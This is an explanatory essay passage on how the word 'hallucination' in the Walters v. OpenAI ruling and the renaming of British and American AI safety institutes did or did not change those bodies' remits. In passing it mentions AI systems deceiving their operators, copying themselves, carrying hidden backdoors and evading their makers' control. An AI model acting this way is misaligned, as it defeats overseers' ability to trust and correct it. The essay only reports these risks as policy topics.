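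*Walters* is a better test because OpenAI could have lost. Two of the court's three reasons for ruling in its favor would hold whatever word people used for the summary, even "fabrication", because Riehl would still have disbelieved it and Walters would still have suffered no loss.

The word could have mattered more to the question of fault. When a problem is recognised and has a name, a company can show that it is working to reduce it. Gibson Dunn, OpenAI's law firm, stressed that its client leads the industry in reducing the risk of hallucinations and in warning users about them. The name may also make false output seem inherent to the technology and impossible to prevent, no matter how careful the company is. But Cason's reasoning works just as well with "mistake", the word she used. Both sides could also use the term, and Walters cited ChatGPT's known tendency to hallucinate as evidence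 against OpenAI.

The warnings did far more to protect OpenAI. Whitford (2025) credits them in the headline *OpenAI's 'hallucination' warnings helped sink radio host's US defamation claims*, and Goldman remarks that this kind of lawsuit has no future if such disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim. The warnings worked because they told users that the output might be false, and a warning about "errors" would have done the same. Goldman also points out that the court judged OpenAI's care by the practice of its industry, where OpenAI more or less sets the standard. That favours large developers, whatever term is used for false output.

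Goldman thinks the ruling is a poor guide to later ones because the claim was so weak. Riehl was an unusually sceptical reader, whereas Holmen feared readers who would assume that a false statement must be partly true. A plaintiff who had lost a job because an employer believed a chatbot's false statement would have a much stronger case, and the warnings might then count for less.

No jury heard Walters's claim. Judges apply legal tests that leave little room for a word's connotations, but jurors may be more like the students in Petersen and Almor's experiment, who judged the company's responsibility differently depending on the wording. If "hallucination" does shift blame away from AI makers, the effect is more likely to appear in a jury trial than in a judge's written opinion.

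## How governments moved from "safety" to "security" and "standards"

Between February 2025 and May 2026, the British and American governments removed the word "safety" from the names of three bodies that study advanced AI. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and an American research consortium became the AI Consortium. Critics saw a retreat from preventing harm, while ministers and some supporters said the main work would continue. Official texts from before and after each change list what the bodies were supposed to study, so they are a better guide to what changed than either side's opinion of the name.

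### Britain's founding remit

Rishi Sunak's government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It had already called the organisation the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce. According to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*, the purpose stayed the same under all three names. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four subjects for early evaluations:

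- capabilities that criminals or terrorists could use, such as help with cybercrime, disinformation or chemical weapons
- societal impacts, including biased output, discrimination, privacy harms and effects on democracy
- the strength of safeguards against people who try to break them
- loss of control, including a system's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself

The document also states that "Both AI safety and security are in scope", so the institute's remit included security 15 months before the word entered its name. The remit also included bias. At the launch, the UK government gave tools for analysing training data for bias as an example of what the institute would provide. Sunak promised that it would examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks.

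The UK government used "safety" more narrowly in its introduction for summit delegates than in the institute's remit, although it wrote both documents for the same occasion. The introduction focused on misuse and loss of control, and left bias, misinformation and mass automation to other international forums. The remit covered discrimination, which was not on the summit's agenda.

### A new name for work that "won't change"

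Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that took office in July 2024, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In his speech, he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and promised economic growth. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, quotes him as saying that the institute's work "won't change", though it also states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The release also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

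Ten days later, Kyle twice explained the new name to Parliament. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that it brought the government "into line with public expectations", but cited no evidence of what the public expected. He added that his department was dealing with bias in other ways, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports technical and social remedies for discrimination, and work on AI assurance, which checks that an AI product is fit for use.

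In a written statement the same day, Kyle (2025) claimed that the new name reflected priorities the staff had "always focused" on. That is hard to reconcile with the founding document, which includes bias and discrimination in one of the four subjects, though the claim may still describe how the staff spent most of their time. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute under both names, also said that it had concentrated on security from the start. But Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, points out that the institute had invited grant applications on how AI might manipulate public opinion or reinforce bias in transport and emergency services. Formally, the government removed one subject, expanded another and left most of the rest in place.

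Observers found it hardest to tell whether loss of control was still part of the institute's work. The press release did not mention it, and Meyer concluded that the institute no longer appeared to be concerned with AI "running amok". Kyle's letter and statement suggest otherwise. Both cited a warning from the International AI Safety Report, a review led by Yoshua Bengio, that danger could come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The first grant fund under the new name, announced in the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, paid for research on "oversight and control" of highly capable systems, and the institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. Meyer's conclusion was reasonable on the day, but it shows how a new name can lead readers to think that work has ended when it continues.

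### What the critics feared

In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, objected that the government had "explicitly cut out" any attention to bias, and said that inaction could turn the public against AI. He cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and found it unclear whether anyone still planned to deal with such harms. Kyle's letter partly answered that, but it named only schemes that his department was already running and offered nothing new to replace the agency's work on bias.

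Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at AI Now, a research group in New York, welcomed the possibility that the government's institute would examine military uses of AI, but worried that officials might apply "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security and so approve systems before they were ready. Attackers can manipulate large AI models or extract sensitive data from their training. Khlaaf therefore wanted independent tests, insulated from partnerships with industry. The press release gave some grounds for concern, because it also announced an agreement between the government and Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute tests.

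Birtwistle's complaint is easier to check, and the documents support it. Khlaaf's depends on the quality of the tests, which can't be judged from either the old name or the new one.

Later material suggests that the government excluded bias but not every effect on society. In 2025 the institute's researchers took part in large experiments on how chatbots change people's political opinions, and the founding document had listed persuasion among the societal impacts. The mission's wording has changed more than its substance. On its *About us* page, the AI Safety Institute had promised to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. The AI Security Institute, which now belongs to the Cabinet Office, aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI and to test ways of reducing them.

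### The American agreement of March 2025

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was about the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" development and use of AI. It led to the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST. NIST (2024) described the institute as advancing "the science of AI safety". Long before any names changed, Republicans called the order "dangerous" and promised to repeal it in their 2024 platform, quoted in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper. President Trump repealed it when he returned to office in January 2025.

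The following month, reports of large staff cuts at NIST alarmed the institute's supporters. In Fortune (2025), Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy warned that the cuts would damage research on "critical AI safety concerns". He argued mainly from security, saying that the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks. Defenders of the safety institute were already using the new government's preferred vocabulary.

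In early March, NIST sent the institute's research partners a new cooperation agreement. Wired obtained it, and the Australian trade magazine B&T summarised Wired's report. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. It now asked members to reduce "ideological biases", whereas the previous agreement had encouraged them to find and correct biases related to gender, race, age or wealth. It had also removed a mention of tools for identifying misinformation.

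Biometric Update, another trade publication, says scientists were instructed to remove all references to the three phrases from their objectives. That sounds like a ban on words, whereas B&T describes a revised list of skills. The revision still mattered, because a fairness specialist who had joined when NIST was asking for that skill now had an agreement that did not list it. NIST kept the name AI Safety Institute for the next three months, although it no longer required its partners to have expertise in AI safety.

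### From "safety" to "standards"

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) quotes him as complaining that "censorship and regulations" had operated "under the guise of national security" and promising that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". Presumably "these standards" meant government requirements, while "Standards" in the new name meant voluntary technical standards. The old institute had no power to regulate, and its agreements with AI companies were voluntary.

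Lutnick's department gave the center six duties. These included testing models for "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and looking for hidden malicious behaviour in systems from adversary countries. The center would also compare American and foreign systems and represent the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". The table compares the problems listed in the British and American texts.

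| Problem | UK, November 2023 | UK, February 2025 | US, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model helps someone make a chemical weapon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model helps with fraud or sexual abuse images | Only as cybercrime | Yes | No |
| A model discriminates against a group | Yes | No, left to the department | No |
| A model deceives its own operators | Yes | Yes, as a risk from models themselves | No |
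| A foreign model contains a hidden backdoor | No | No, but the institute tests models from any country | Yes |

Britain and the United States both kept the tests for weapons and hacking, and both stopped mentioning bias. The British minister also referred to models that might escape control, but the American department did not, so "security" and "standards" do not refer to one shared policy that replaced "safety".

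Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. In an opinion article for the Harvard Kennedy School, Carvao (2025) called the new name "a mark of a deeper change in national priorities", from reducing long-term risk to innovation and speed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a notice from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie emphasised "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The center's list of duties partly supports both views. It still includes testing, as MacKenzie's account implies, but it also includes defending American companies from foreign regulation, which was not the old institute's responsibility and suggests the change of purpose that Carvao described. Advocates of the center also had reason to stress continuity, because Congress still had to be persuaded to fund it.

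### The consortium and an untraceable change

The AI Safety Institute Consortium kept its name for almost a year after the institute itself was renamed. On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members to join the more than 280 organisations that had taken part. It would focus on measurement, innovation and the adoption of American AI. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* traces the new name and scope to a recommendation in the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan.

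One of the six new task groups, Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, will work with an intelligence research agency on misinformation, leaks of sensitive data and faulty reasoning, so that analysts can rely on language models. Another will develop tools to assess the risks and impacts of AI, and NIST has restarted an earlier group on chemical and biological security. Misinformation had disappeared from the members' agreement in March 2025 and returned 14 months later as a problem for intelligence work. The new government evidently accepted the subject when it had a different purpose.

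It is unclear how much the consortium's work changed. FedScoop notes that NIST had not published records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Without those records, readers can compare only the announcements made under each name.

### "Super intelligence", a change of name alone

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump had argued at the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then let his social media followers choose between "super" and "superior". About 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super".

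This order changed the word but deliberately kept the law the same, which makes it closer to an experiment than the earlier renamings. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that SI includes whatever federal law already defines as AI, meaning a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. A program that recommends films would qualify, although researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. Existing regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term. According to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026), the department applied the order even to emails and job titles but also preserved legal language.

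CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The opening description of the center's role on NIST's CAISSI page matches the one from June 2025, except that "commercial AI systems" has become "commercial SI systems". Trump's adviser Michael Kratsios had 60 days to draft a new legal definition for Congress. If Congress adopted one with a different scope, the new word would begin to matter in law, though only because of its definition.

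The center has also changed in ways that have little to do with its name. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the administration hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. A successor resigned after a few months. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. By August, members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. It still publishes guidance, and NIST is inviting comments until February 2027 on a CAISSI draft about measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks. In the autumn, officials asked the center's staff to report informally to the White House. Critics fear political interference with its findings, while others hope the connection will bring money and influence.

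These events could matter far more to the public's protection from dangerous models than the change from "safety" to "standards". The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* credits CAISI with consistently rigorous work despite its small budget. The center had therefore done good work without "safety" in its name, and the trouble with its reports began before the term "super intelligence" appeared.

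### The summits and the network of institutes

International summits on AI have changed their name every time.

| Date | Place | Name |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park | AI Safety Summit |
| May 2024 | Seoul | AI Seoul Summit |
| February 2025 | Paris | AI Action Summit |
| February 2026 | New Delhi | AI Impact Summit |

The AI summits dropped "safety" from their title in May 2024, half a year before the American election, so Trump's return cannot explain that change. The Seoul meeting that month added innovation and inclusivity to safety as themes. By the Paris summit, some governments were openly hostile to the old word. US Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had not come to talk about AI safety, "the title of the conference a couple of years ago", but about AI opportunity. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration, which referred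 to inclusive AI and reducing digital divides. Kyle renamed the British institute that same week, and Meyer thinks Britain was following Washington. The timing fits, but the British government gave its own reasons, and no published document shows that American pressure led to the new name.

The summits' agenda broadened when they dropped the word "safety". Bletchley had set bias and mass automation aside, and Paris took up inclusion. The British institute also dropped the word, but its remit narrowed. These opposite changes suggest that the word itself did not determine what an organisation worked on.

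The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. An opinion article on Tech Policy Press argued that the American change of course had put the network's future in question, because CAISI seemed to want other countries to follow its lead rather than collaborate. The network survived, but its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, when the British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The new name describes methods that the members could agree on without agreeing on which harms to prevent.

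### "Alignment" in European law

The EU was writing "safety" and "alignment" into its rules while Britain and the United States were renaming their institutes. The EU AI Act of 2024 uses "alignment" in its AI sense in two places, and neither requires anyone to align a model.

One is recital 110, in the introduction that explains the law's purpose. It lists risks from the most capable general-purpose models, including unintended problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". Courts can use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital creates no duty by itself. The other is Annex XI, which lists the technical documents that developers of models with "systemic risk" must keep and show to regulators on request. Where applicable, these must describe how the developer tested the model against attack and adapted it, "including alignment and fine-tuning". This item requires only an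 accurate description, so a company whose alignment work was poor could still comply with it.

The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet the Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show in another way that they comply. The chapter on the most capable models is called "Safety and Security". It lists loss of control among four risks that signatories must always assess, and names misalignment as a possible source.

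It also lists misalignment with human intent and misalignment with human values as separate tendencies of models. This distinction is close to the one between Christiano's intent alignment and Russell's value alignment. The list also includes discriminatory bias and a tendency to "hallucinate", with the quotation marks in the original. Signatories have to consider these tendencies when looking for serious risks. A developer who avoided the word "alignment" would still have to examine whether people could lose control of the model, because the duty depends on the risk and not on the term used.

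### Signs of a return in late 2026

In Washington, "security" was still the preferred word in the summer of 2026. Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* kept only security from the three qualities in the title of Biden's order. A House bill, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would have given the center a permanent legal basis and changed its name again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill's last line mistakenly keeps "Standards" in the name.

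Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee approved Representative Jay Obernolte's bill on 25 June. The draft of 16 June doesn't contain the words "safety", "alignment" or "bias", but it includes work on robustness and interpretability, which researchers commonly count as safety or alignment. It would authorise $20 million a year, twice the center's present allocation, but would give the director no power to regulate and would leave the publication of evaluations to the director's discretion. Someone worried about dangerous models might reasonably prefer this bill, with its extra money, to one that only restored the word "safety".

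The word "safety" reappeared in politics from September. After alarming reports of AI systems evading their makers' control, Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under what the Associated Press calls a voluntary safety pact. This appears to be the "SI accord" described in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). The administration has not explained how it will check whether companies comply. The Associated Press also used "safety" in its headline, calling CAISSI the "US center for AI safety", presumably because readers would understand the word. Lutnick had dropped it 17 months earlier.

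On 5 November, just after the Democrats had won control of Congress, the industry group Chamber of Progress asked the new members to set "AI safety standards". The group hoped for more attention to consumer protection (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). The organisers at Bletchley had worried instead about loss of control, so the word "safety" may be returning with another meaning. By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills on AI (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The new majority takes over in January 2027, and the wording of its laws is still unknown.

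### Whether the names drove the remits

Four questions help show whether a new name caused a change or only labeled it, and the answers differ for each renaming. The table covers timing, content and other possible causes, and the comparison cases come after it.

| Renaming | What changed first | Change in content | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute, February 2025 | Name and remit on the same day | Bias removed, work on crime expanded | A new government, possibly American influence |
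| US institute, June 2025 | The partners' agreement, three months earlier | Fairness removed, foreign competition added | A new president |
| US consortium, May 2026 | The policy, in the 2025 Action Plan | Unclear, because earlier records are not public | The same president's policy |
| "Super intelligence", September 2026 | The name | None in the legal definition | The president's taste |

In the United States, the Republican Party promised to repeal the safety order, won the election and repealed it. NIST then rewrote its agreement with the institute's partners. Lutnick renamed the institute only after that, so the new name cannot have caused the earlier decisions. In Britain, Kyle announced the new name and the new remit together, so timing alone doesn't show whether one caused the other. But the institute's founding document had already allowed security work under the name "safety", and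 one sentence in a press release was enough to remove bias from the remit. Kyle could have issued that sentence without changing the name. If he had changed only the name, the work on discrimination could have continued, as the work on loss of control did.

Comparisons with other governments offer weak support for the same conclusion. Canada and Japan also founded safety institutes in 2024 but did not rename them when Britain and the United States renamed theirs. If their institutes had kept working on bias while otherwise resembling the British one, that would be some evidence that the name mattered, but their governments, budgets and laws also differed. The European code is a more useful comparison because it has both "safety" and "security" in its chapter title and still covers discriminatory bias. The word "security" therefore does not by itself exclude the subject.

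The March 2025 agreement is the strongest case for an effect of wording, because NIST used it to tell its partners what it wanted from them. Removing "AI fairness" from the list of skills changed what NIST was asking for. The new government was still the reason for the removal, but its decision reached researchers through the wording.

The names may still have had slower effects on recruitment. A researcher who studies discrimination might not apply to a security institute, while a former intelligence analyst might be more likely to. Such a shift would be easier to detect at the British institute, because its American counterpart lost two directors and stopped publishing its evaluations in the same period, and either event could have deterred applicants regardless of the name.
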